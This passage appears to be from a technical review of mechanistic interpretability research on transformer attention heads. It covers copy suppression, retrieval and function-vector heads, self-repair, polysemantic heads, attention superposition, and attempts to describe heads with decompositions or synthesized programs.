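Stronger evidence comes from how these heads represent numbers. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's outputs and found ten features that track a number's last digit. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". They subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth", added the feature for 7, and applied the head. In the result, "eighth" scored higher than the other ordinal words.

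When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was lower, because the head generally favours numbers above the successor over numbers below it. They also failed for days and letters. The ten features therefore explain only part of how the head produces its output.

### Lowering a token's probability

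Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attended to "Mary" and lowered its logit. These "negative name movers" were puzzling because "Mary" was the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one of them, head 7 in layer 10, by studying it on ordinary web text.

In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 then attends from "and" to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The head suppresses tokens that the model is about to repeat. In the sentence about Mary, the repeated token is correct, so the head makes the correct prediction less likely.

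The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's output for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also built queries that each represented a prediction of one token. For 95.7% of these queries, the best-matching key in the vocabulary was the key for the predicted token.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this suppression accounts for, they kept only the part of each output that lowered the attended token's logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages. The modified head preserved 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the predicted probabilities.

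Restricting only where the head read from preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it wrote preserved 81.1%. "Suppress the attended token" therefore describes the head less completely than "attend to tokens that the model is predicting". The account also does not cover exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Nobody knows why models learn such heads. They may correct overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 made GPT-2 small underconfident on balance, whereas the intact model was overconfident. But McDougall and colleagues point out that this could be a side effect of suppressing careless copying.

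### Facts and answers

A head can also supply a fact about the token it attends to. One of the skip-trigrams Elhage and colleagues found is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which begins "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The model had only one layer and no MLPs, so the head's weights linked the country to its parliament. Elhage and colleagues found this by reading the weights, without intervening on the model as it processed a text.

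More recent work has looked at how heads find answers in long texts. An earlier method for detecting such "retrieval heads" looks for cases where the token that a head attends to most is also the token that the model writes next. By design, it misses heads that read one thing and write another. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead score each head by what it writes towards the correct answer y:

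α_ij (v_j W_O) · u_y

Here u_y is the output vector for y. The measure sums this quantity over the passage that contains the answer and subtracts the amount that other text of the same length would contribute. In the paper's illustration, the correct answer is "Yuki" and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One gives it a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the other adds 1.3 with a weight of only 0.08.

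They tested the method on questions that share little or no wording with the relevant passage. To disable a head, they replaced its query with an average one, which removed the information specific to the current input. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads disabled. ROUGE-L measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| How the researchers chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L |
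|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Attended token matches written token, on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attended token matches written token, on the non-literal questions | 0.337 |
| Attention to the relevant passage | 0.148 |
| What the head writes towards the answer | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because those methods differ only in whether they account for the head's output. Accounting for it gave little or no advantage in two of the six models, and in Gemma-3-27B, attention alone was the better guide when the researchers disabled 20 or more heads.

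If heads are chosen because they raise the correct answer's logit, finding that the model needs them may be circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that raised this logit just as strongly but drew on text outside the relevant passage, and this barely affected the answers.

Disabling the top heads also left the models' scores near normal on arithmetic and on facts learned in training, such as which country Paris belongs to. But it cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The heads that fetch answers from a text seem to be largely separate from the components that recall facts learned in training.

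The scores are less reliable for individual heads. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, the top ten shared only two heads with the score-based top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They recommend interpreting the top-scoring heads as collectively important.

*HeadMem* (2026) found that disabling 16 retrieval heads, out of 1,024 heads in a Llama model, lowered the model's score on a long-text test from 82.5 to 54.4, although the test had only 20 examples. These heads match words from the question, so they can miss relevant text that doesn't contain those words. If a text contains "x = 7" and later "y = x", and the question asks which variables equal 7, the heads retrieve the first statement but not the second.

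### Signalling a task

Some heads write information about which task to perform. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. To find the heads that carried the task, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact lists and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

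For each task, "Function Vectors in Large Language Models" adds the average outputs of the ten best heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and calls the sum a function vector. It then gives the model a new word with no examples and adds the vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with function vector |
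|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks and cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time. Adding the function vector for opposites raised this to 67.7%.

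A function vector doesn't contain the answer, since it comes from prompts about other words. Adding it in the late layers has far less effect, which suggests that later components have to carry out the task. Converting the vector to logits often gives words of the right type, such as capital cities, but a vector rebuilt from those words alone doesn't work as well. A list of promoted tokens therefore doesn't fully describe the output of these heads.

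*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to occur only at the colon just before an answer. The paper's method made Qwen3 models perform tasks without examples, but it failed to do so with Gemma 3 models.

The heads that write function vectors are mostly different from induction heads, but the two kinds are related. Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap between the top 2% of heads of each kind in seven of their twelve models, and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads. Many acted as induction heads earlier in training before becoming function-vector heads, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

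*From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a similar shift in OLMo-2-7B. Early in training, after 9 billion tokens, heads that directly favour a copied answer contributed 0.71 to its logit advantage, enough to double its odds. By 336 billion tokens, their contribution had fallen below 0.10. The study selected the heads again at each stage, so these figures don't track the same set of heads.

### Counts and lengths

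A head's output can also represent a quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a single head could count the characters in the current line. Suppose the head gives each token since the last line break a weight of 0.05 and gives the line break the remaining weight. The line break's value vector is zero. The other tokens' value vectors all point in the same direction, and each one's length is the number of characters in its token. After tokens of 4, 3 and 6 characters, the output's length is 0.05 × (4 + 3 + 6) = 0.65.

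This design is simplified, but the paper found both of its parts in real heads. Their attention patterns give a rough character count based on the number of tokens since the line break, and their OV circuits adjust that count for the tokens' lengths. Each head's output is still a weighted average of value vectors, but the useful information in it is the number of characters since the line break, and the words' meanings play no part.

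*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Three heads in layer 18 draw on the token in the request that names the unit of length. The total length of the vectors they add from that token peaks just before the sentence reaches the target, which shows when the heads are active but not what they write.

### Self-repair

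When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. Researchers call this self-repair. Of the eight most influential replacements, four already behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved differently, such as by attending equally to both names.

McDougall and colleagues studied the compensation and found two mechanisms, which depend on how later heads respond when the name movers promote a name.

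| Later heads | Response when name movers promote "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Result of removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend more to "Mary" | Lower its logit | Less suppression |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" | Raise its logit | More copying |

Suppose the name movers add 3 to the gap and the negative heads subtract 1, for a total of 2. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with nothing to suppress, so their contribution rises from −1 to 0. If backup heads then add 1.5, the gap is 1.5. The ablation lowers the gap by only 0.5, although the name movers had been adding 3.

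In GPT-2 small, two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. The rest came from other components, including the backup heads, whose mechanism is less clear. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for the correct name from the signal the backup heads receive, most of these heads behaved much as before, so they must respond to something else that the name movers write.

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation arises from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so this part of the compensation does not require dropout.

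Measuring what a head writes directly to the logits avoids the problem of compensation, but it misses heads that work through other components, such as the S-inhibition heads. Removing heads in groups helps only if the group includes the backups. Wang and colleagues tested this by isolating the 26 heads they had identified, which reproduced 87% of the logit gap on their own. But by searching, they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the isolated heads and the full model very differently. The resulting logit gaps differed by up to 3.09, while the intact model's gap was 3.56, so the model must have had ways of choosing the name that the 26 heads did not include.

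## Whether one head does one job

Names such as "name mover" and "successor head" describe what a head does on the texts researchers chose to study, and the same head may behave differently on other texts. Kamath and colleagues say the labels in their diagrams refer to a head's role on one prompt, which they don't expect to be its only role. He, Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) that successor heads also complete acronyms, copy tokens and favour numbers larger than an earlier one.

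A head that seems to have many jobs may be polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. Or it may have one behaviour so general that a few examples of it look unrelated. One behaviour may also be spread over several heads, none of which shows it clearly alone. Splitting a head into parts would make sense if it is polysemantic, but it would be a mistake if the head has one general behaviour, and it wouldn't help much if several heads produce the behaviour together.

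### A head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues found a clear example of a polysemantic head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had linked this head to line lengths. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break and computes the width of the line, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before. When Luger and colleagues looked at where the head attends most strongly in ordinary text, they found two more behaviours.

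| Behaviour | Example | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | The end of a line | From a line break to the previous line break |
| Split years | "1776", which enters the model as "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Split words | "interpretability", which enters as "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

These behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at. They can easily share a head because each starts from a different kind of token, and the head computes a separate set of attention weights at every position.

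Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar queries and keys, so the table might describe one behaviour three times. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote the most, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

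Luger and colleagues treat such clusters only as a hint, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention scores. They propose, but haven't run, a more direct test, which is to build three heads that each carry out one behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original head.

Even a behaviour that is easy to name can be hard to describe exactly. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attribution for individual years had suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, because it paired a feature for "1" at the attended position with a feature for the three-digit ending at the current position, and the model splits all of those years in the same way. Nothing in the attention patterns or the attributions had indicated the cut-off at 1986.

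### Polysemantic heads without superposition

A neuron in an MLP can also respond to unrelated things. He and colleagues mention neurons that respond to both academic citations and Korean text. A neuron adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever activates it. If that vector is (1, 2) and the neuron's strength is 3, it adds (3, 6) for either a citation or Korean text. Later components can distinguish the two only by combining this neuron's output with that of other neurons. This is superposition, in which features overlap and no single unit identifies any one of them.

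A head can write in more than one direction. In GPT-2 small, its output can vary in 64 dimensions, so a head could write (2, 0) when it joins a split year and (0, 2) when it joins a split word. A later component that reads only the first number would respond to split years but not to split words, regardless of what other heads write. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition. They haven't determined which is true of the line-width head.

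### One behaviour that looks like many

QK attribution also led to a different conclusion about heads that Kamath and colleagues had studied on multiple-choice questions. One of their prompts asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". Certain heads attend to option B because a "correct answer" feature is active there. They attend to this feature in general, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the feature at option B and adding it at A or C, which changed the model's answer.

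Luger and colleagues then examined one of these heads on ordinary text. The examples with the strongest attention included a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. This time, principal component analysis showed that the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud rather than clusters.

In each example the researchers analysed, the OV circuit copied content from the attended position. The key side had a feature that marked some content as relevant, and the query side had a feature for being about to produce that kind of content. However, the features were different each time. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never appeared together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one behaviour or a collection of similar ones.

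The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave a similar result. Suppose three features have the directions below, and the key matrix turns each into a vector of two numbers.

| Feature | Direction in the residual stream | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Relevant sentiment | (0, 1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) |
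| Unrelated | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first two features are at right angles in the residual stream, but their keys have a cosine of 0.99. Any query that matches one will also match the other, so the head treats them as almost the same. Luger and colleagues found this pattern in the real head. Before the multiplication, the "correct answer" feature was nearly at right angles to other features that marked relevant content, but afterward those were the features closest to it. The query side gave a similar result. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

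Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they analysed only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against the rest. "Attends to relevant content" is so loose that almost any example would fit it.

Many heads may be harder to classify than either of these. For instance, the researchers isolated one mechanism in the same-set suppression head but couldn't cleanly separate the head's other behaviour from it.

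### How many heads are polysemantic

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. They joined the twelve context vectors in each layer end to end and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Each feature is then a direction of 768 numbers, made up of twelve slices of 64, one for each head. If d_k is the slice for head k, that head's share of the feature is

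|d_k| / (|d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_12|)

For example, if one slice has a length of 3, two others have lengths of 0.5 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 3 / 4 = 0.75.

For each of the 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features in which that head had the largest share and read texts that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had features that seemed unrelated.

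The researchers checked one of those heads, head 2 in layer 10, without using the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the string of characters after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote texts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 2 increased the model's loss the most on both tasks.

This is good evidence about one head, but the 90% figure depends on a person's judgement of which features are related. The answer-selection head might well have failed the same test, since a feature for quiz answers and a feature for sentiment labels look unrelated until someone examines the queries and keys. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a pattern at a different level of abstraction. The opposite error is also possible, because a head whose top ten features agree may do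 something else that those ten don't show.

The autoencoders also revealed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5, heads 1 and 5, that seemed to have the same job. Kissane and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. In random text with one matching token before the prediction, head 5's attention to the predicted token was about 0.7 and head 1's was less than 0.3. With two or more matching tokens, head 1's attention rose above 0.7. In real text with longer matches, the researchers replaced a matching token so that only one remained. Head 1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

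### Behaviours spread over several heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one behaviour can be spread over several heads while each of those heads also takes part in other behaviours. Redundancy, where several heads can each do the same job, isn't enough to count as superposition. Kamath and colleagues, for example, had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to stop the model from completing a second "Aunt" with "Sally". They suspect they needed so many because later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

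*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the term only for layers that spread a set of computations across a smaller number of heads, as when five behaviours are spread over two heads. Two behaviours spread over five heads would not count.

Small artificial models can meet this definition. In one example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers created five "true" attention heads with random weights, each of which attended to few positions and moved little information. They then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the five heads' combined output. The two trained heads represented all five behaviours in an overlapping arrangement, much as a small MLP can represent more features than it has neurons.

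The LessWrong post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* discusses an earlier, less convincing toy model in which two heads shared a task. One head made a prediction, and the other cancelled it if the attended token was the wrong one. The researchers who analysed that model decided that it wasn't really superposition, because each head did a separate part of the work.

These models show that training can produce attention superposition, at least on tasks designed to need it. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected it occurs in real language models but had "no confirmed example". They would be convinced by a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several heads are viewed together, or by one hidden in the weak attention of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when its attention is strong. The line-breaking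 heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify, since each makes sense on its own.

### Units that could replace heads

If heads are the wrong units, one alternative is the features learned by attention-output autoencoders, such as those Kissane and colleagues trained. Each feature can draw on several heads in a layer. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of that layer's benefit to the model's predictions, depending on the layer. The researchers judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable.

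Such features can reveal what a head's output contains. In the task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small uses information about the repeated name's position, but they had not identified exactly what that information was. Features from layer 5 suggested that it was whether the name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this in layers 5 and 6 by replacing the attention output at the second "John" with output from altered prompts. Changing all the names and adding filler text, while keeping the order around "and", preserved 93% of the logit gap, whereas changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. Both figures are relative to setting those outputs to zero.

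Attention-output autoencoders describe what a layer wrote, but they don't explain why the heads attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues add that different heads can produce the same feature on different prompts, and that the feature appears only at the position that receives the information.

Jermyn and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders to show both ends of the movement. An encoder first measures how strongly a feature is present at each position. The transcoder then moves the feature using a learned mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns:

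strength at position i = Σ_h w_h Σ_j α_ij^h a_j

Here a_j is the feature's strength at position j, α_ij^h is head h's attention weight, and w_h is how much the feature uses that head. A decoder then multiplies the result by a fixed output vector.

The numbers w_h can be negative, so a feature can use attention patterns that no single head could produce. For example, one head might give 0.9 of its attention to the current token and 0.1 to the previous one, while another gives 0.3 and 0.7. Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves 0.6 on the current token and −0.6 on the previous one, a pattern that measures how the feature changes from one token to the next. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that combined positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one. They compare these to edge detectors in image recognition.

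To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features as the unrestricted version, and these features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They said this result moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

The evidence is indirect, because the restricted version would also do worse if heads worked together but each head's part made sense on its own. For instance, the unrestricted features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to do induction. Jermyn also co-wrote *HeadVis*, which still described attention superposition as unconfirmed.

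Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. They also cover only one layer at a time, but some behaviours may span several. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. But the researchers chose those layers because they had clear induction heads, so the two layers may overlap more than most pairs do.

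He and colleagues tried to learn the attention patterns as well. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces a layer with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. Each small head has its own vectors w_v and w_o, and computes

strength at position i = Σ_j α_ij (x_j · w_v)

before adding that number times w_o to the output. At each position, only the strongest small heads are active. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32, with 128 active.

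Some of the small heads have very specific jobs. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three of them fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three conditions. Three other small heads identify 62 in the same way.

He et al. report that about 25% of their small heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads. This doesn't necessarily show superposition either. One of these small heads predicts "you" by induction and draws about equally on heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. Both are ordinary induction heads, so the behaviour is already visible in each.

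The small heads aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share their query and key matrices. Most of the small heads are never active, which wastes much of the computation. The errors also resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so both methods may be missing the same things. Early attempts to find small heads that read one another's output through queries or keys, as induction requires, failed.

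### Splitting the weights

The methods above train a new network to imitate an attention layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire summarised on its website the day after *HeadVis* came out, instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + a small remainder

Each component reads one direction and writes one direction. This decomposition resembles a singular value decomposition, but it can have more components than the matrix has dimensions, and training selects them by their effect on the model's predictions. Only a few components should be necessary at any position. The rest should be removable in any combination, including the most damaging ones an adversarial search can find.

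The researchers applied this to a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They treated each layer's query matrix as one object covering all six heads, and did the same for the keys. This allowed a component to extend over several heads, and most components did. An attention score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of query and key components. The researchers examined three behaviours in the second layer in detail.

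| Query component responds to | Key component responds to | Result | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | Attention to the last few tokens | Most heads, especially head 1 |
| Nearly every token | Punctuation, line breaks and some common words | Attention to earlier boundaries in the text | Almost every head, at different distances |
| Verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "it", or in a related pair "there" | Attention from the verb to "it" or "there" | Mainly head 3, and to a lesser extent head 5 |

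The first two behaviours involve the same query component. Ablating it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query components had no visible effect. Removing only the term for the pair in the first row also eliminated this attention, so the behaviour depends on that pair.

This is stronger evidence of distributed behaviour than the comparison with single-head transcoders, because the components are parts of the original weights and the researchers intervened on them. But it isn't the confirmed case of superposition that Luger and colleagues asked for. Head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so the first behaviour is easy to see in that head alone. The behaviour involving "it" comes mostly from head 3. The paper doesn't claim to have found superposition, and three behaviours in a layer of six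 heads don't meet its definition of superposition.

The layer might still meet that definition. It has 15 active query components and 48 active key components, so there are 720 possible pairs. If more than six of these pairs correspond to separate behaviours spread across the same six heads, the layer would perform more computations than it has heads. To establish this, someone would have to work out what those pairs do and show that they affect the predictions.

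The decomposition also has to be accurate for its components to count as the model's own mechanisms. Randomly removing the components that the method considers unnecessary raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a loss the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Adversarial removal does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

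The adversarial test can show that a set of components only partly explains a prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping just six components raised that to 0.895, but when an adversarial search could restore any of the discarded components, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six were enough to produce the word, but they left out most of what keeps other parts of the model from interfering. A set of 150 components withstood the search much better, with a probability of 0.443.

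### The high-rank problem

Even the right unit may be hard to describe if it has a high rank, meaning that it works with many independent directions at once. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A head that copies whichever token it attends to needs an OV circuit of rank 3. A unit with only one output direction can copy only one of these tokens, so copying all three takes three such units, even though each follows the same rule.

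Attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention all use units with one output direction, so they split induction into many pieces. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token comes next by induction", including one just for "board". A polysemantic head would also be split into many pieces, so the number of pieces can't show whether a head has many jobs or one general job.

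Jermyn and colleagues tried to reassemble such pieces by grouping features that used the same mixture of heads. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural dividing line between narrow and broad behaviours, though the researchers had thought there might be many small groups for narrow patterns and a few large ones for copying.

Queries and keys have a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary". The model completed the name with "Sue". Two separate matches drew attention to the earlier "Sue". The table uses invented scores to show the pattern.

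| | Key feature: follows "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature: "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Query feature: name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 |

In a QK circuit of rank 1, each score is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. If both scores on the diagonal are 3, the other two must multiply to 9, so neither can be zero. The circuit therefore needs a rank of at least 2 to produce this table, and Kamath and colleagues say that even this greatly simplifies what they saw.

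Attempts to use simpler queries and keys have run into this limit. Jermyn et al. struggled to reproduce attention patterns from rank-1 query-key pairs. He et al. found that performance dropped when they shortened the queries and keys of their small heads, so they kept the full length and had groups of heads share the same queries and keys.

Parameter decomposition allows a behaviour to use several rank-1 components, but researchers still have to work out which ones belong together. The procedure in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* groups components that are important at the same position, so it can miss the link between an induction head's query and key components, which may never be important at the same position.

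Luger and colleagues think many units might need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features. Others may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head. The answer-selection head could be one of these, because it seems to apply one rule to many kinds of content.

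## How many heads can be described by a simple rule

If trained heads are the simple matchers that Thomas described, a short rule should predict where each one attends in new text, and replacing the head with that rule should leave the model's predictions largely unchanged.

### Writing a program for each head

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested both predictions by having a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads. They studied BERT and GPT-2 small, with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704, and Llama-3B, with 672. For each head, they took these steps:

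1. They ran the model on simple stories from a collection called TinyStories and recorded the head's attention weights.
2. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed the token pairs involved in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. The function could call standard software for analysing grammar.
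4. They scored the function against the head's real attention, showed the language model where it had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version scored higher.

The 1,664 final programs cost about $150 in total. Each program receives only the text, not the model's internal vectors, so it can succeed only if the words and their order are enough to predict the head's attention.

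The score is the overlap between the program's weights P and the head's real weights α, also called intersection over union:

overlap = Σ min(α_ij, P_ij) / Σ max(α_ij, P_ij)

Suppose a text has two tokens and the program always attends to the first one.

| | Head's weight | Program's weight | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 to token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From token 2 to token 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
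| From token 2 to token 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The overlap is 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67. Because each token's weights sum to 1, the overlap equals (1 − m) / (1 + m), where m is the fraction of attention that the program puts in the wrong place. Here m is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

Hayes and colleagues then matched each head with the best-fitting program in the library, even if the language model had written that program for a different head. The mean overlap was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. An overlap of 69% means that about 18% of the attention is in the wrong place, and 79% means about 12%. The paper's appendix gives lower means, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. BERT's heads were harder to imitate.

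The researchers replaced the heads' real weights with the programs' weights while the model ran, starting with the heads the programs fit best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the stories rose by as little as 16%. On six multiple-choice tests, mostly of science and common sense, accuracy did not fall significantly until 30–40% of the heads had been replaced. The researchers conclude that programs can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to that share of heads. But each test had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a modest decline could go undetected.

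### Why a good fit may mean little

Many of the well-fitted heads attend mainly to the first token, which usually means they are writing little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) put 35–63% of heads in this category on its own test inputs. Such heads are easy to imitate. A program that always picks the first token would have an overlap of 0.55 with a head that gives that token 0.708 of its attention, the average Cunningham and Muça Cirone found in Llama-3.1-8B. The program would still miss everything the head does when it is active. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and evenly spread attention, but not with always picking the first token, which is a much stronger baseline.

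The researchers compared the programs with deletion, setting the heads' outputs to zero in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. The researchers infer that the best-fitting heads in TinyLlama are mostly attention sinks that the model can do without. On the multiple-choice tests, programs and deletion gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were replaced or deleted. The stable accuracy of those two models therefore mainly shows that they don't need these heads for the tests.

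Comparing the programs with deletion may also make them look better than they are, because a first-token program preserves any constant vector that later layers rely on, while deletion sets the head's output to zero and removes that vector. Replacing each head's output with its average would have been a fairer comparison.

Another control gave heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a first-token head. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% when only 5–10% of the heads had the wrong programs. This shows that the attention pattern matters, but it is weak evidence that the right programs capture much detail. A head that normally attends to the first token will write large, unwanted vectors if a program sends its attention elsewhere.

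For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was written for another head. Many heads might share programs because they follow the same few rules. But the programs written for TinyLlama's own heads had a mean overlap of only 28%, compared with 67% for the best ones in the appendix. The language model that wrote the programs was therefore poor at working out a head's rule from examples of that head, and most of the fit came from searching the library.

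Simple stories can also fail to distinguish between rules. One of the paper's sample prompts describes head 1 (counting from 0) in GPT-2's first layer on an 11-token sentence, where nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself. "Attend to the current token" fits that sentence well. But Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of the weights showed that this head matches identical tokens, so in longer text it also attends to earlier copies. The sample sentence has no repeated tokens, so both rules predict the same attention map for it.

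Even a perfect program would describe only part of a head. The programs replace the query and key matrices, which hold half of a head's parameters in GPT-2 small. The learned value and output matrices are unchanged, and they are still applied to whatever earlier layers have stored at each position. For example, a program could make an induction head attend to the right token, but the learned matrices would still copy it.

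### Simple heads and unneeded heads

Researchers were pruning (removing) heads from trained models well before they tried to replace them with programs. Hayes et al. recount that Voita et al. and Michel et al. both found in 2019 that many heads could be removed without much harm. Pruning tests whether a model needs a head, not whether a rule describes it. The model might depend on a head that does something trivial, or do fine without a complicated one because other heads duplicate its work.

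Experiments with fixed attention patterns come closer to testing whether a simple rule can describe a head. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Raganato and colleagues (2020) gave all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model a fixed pattern based on position, and translation quality did not drop.

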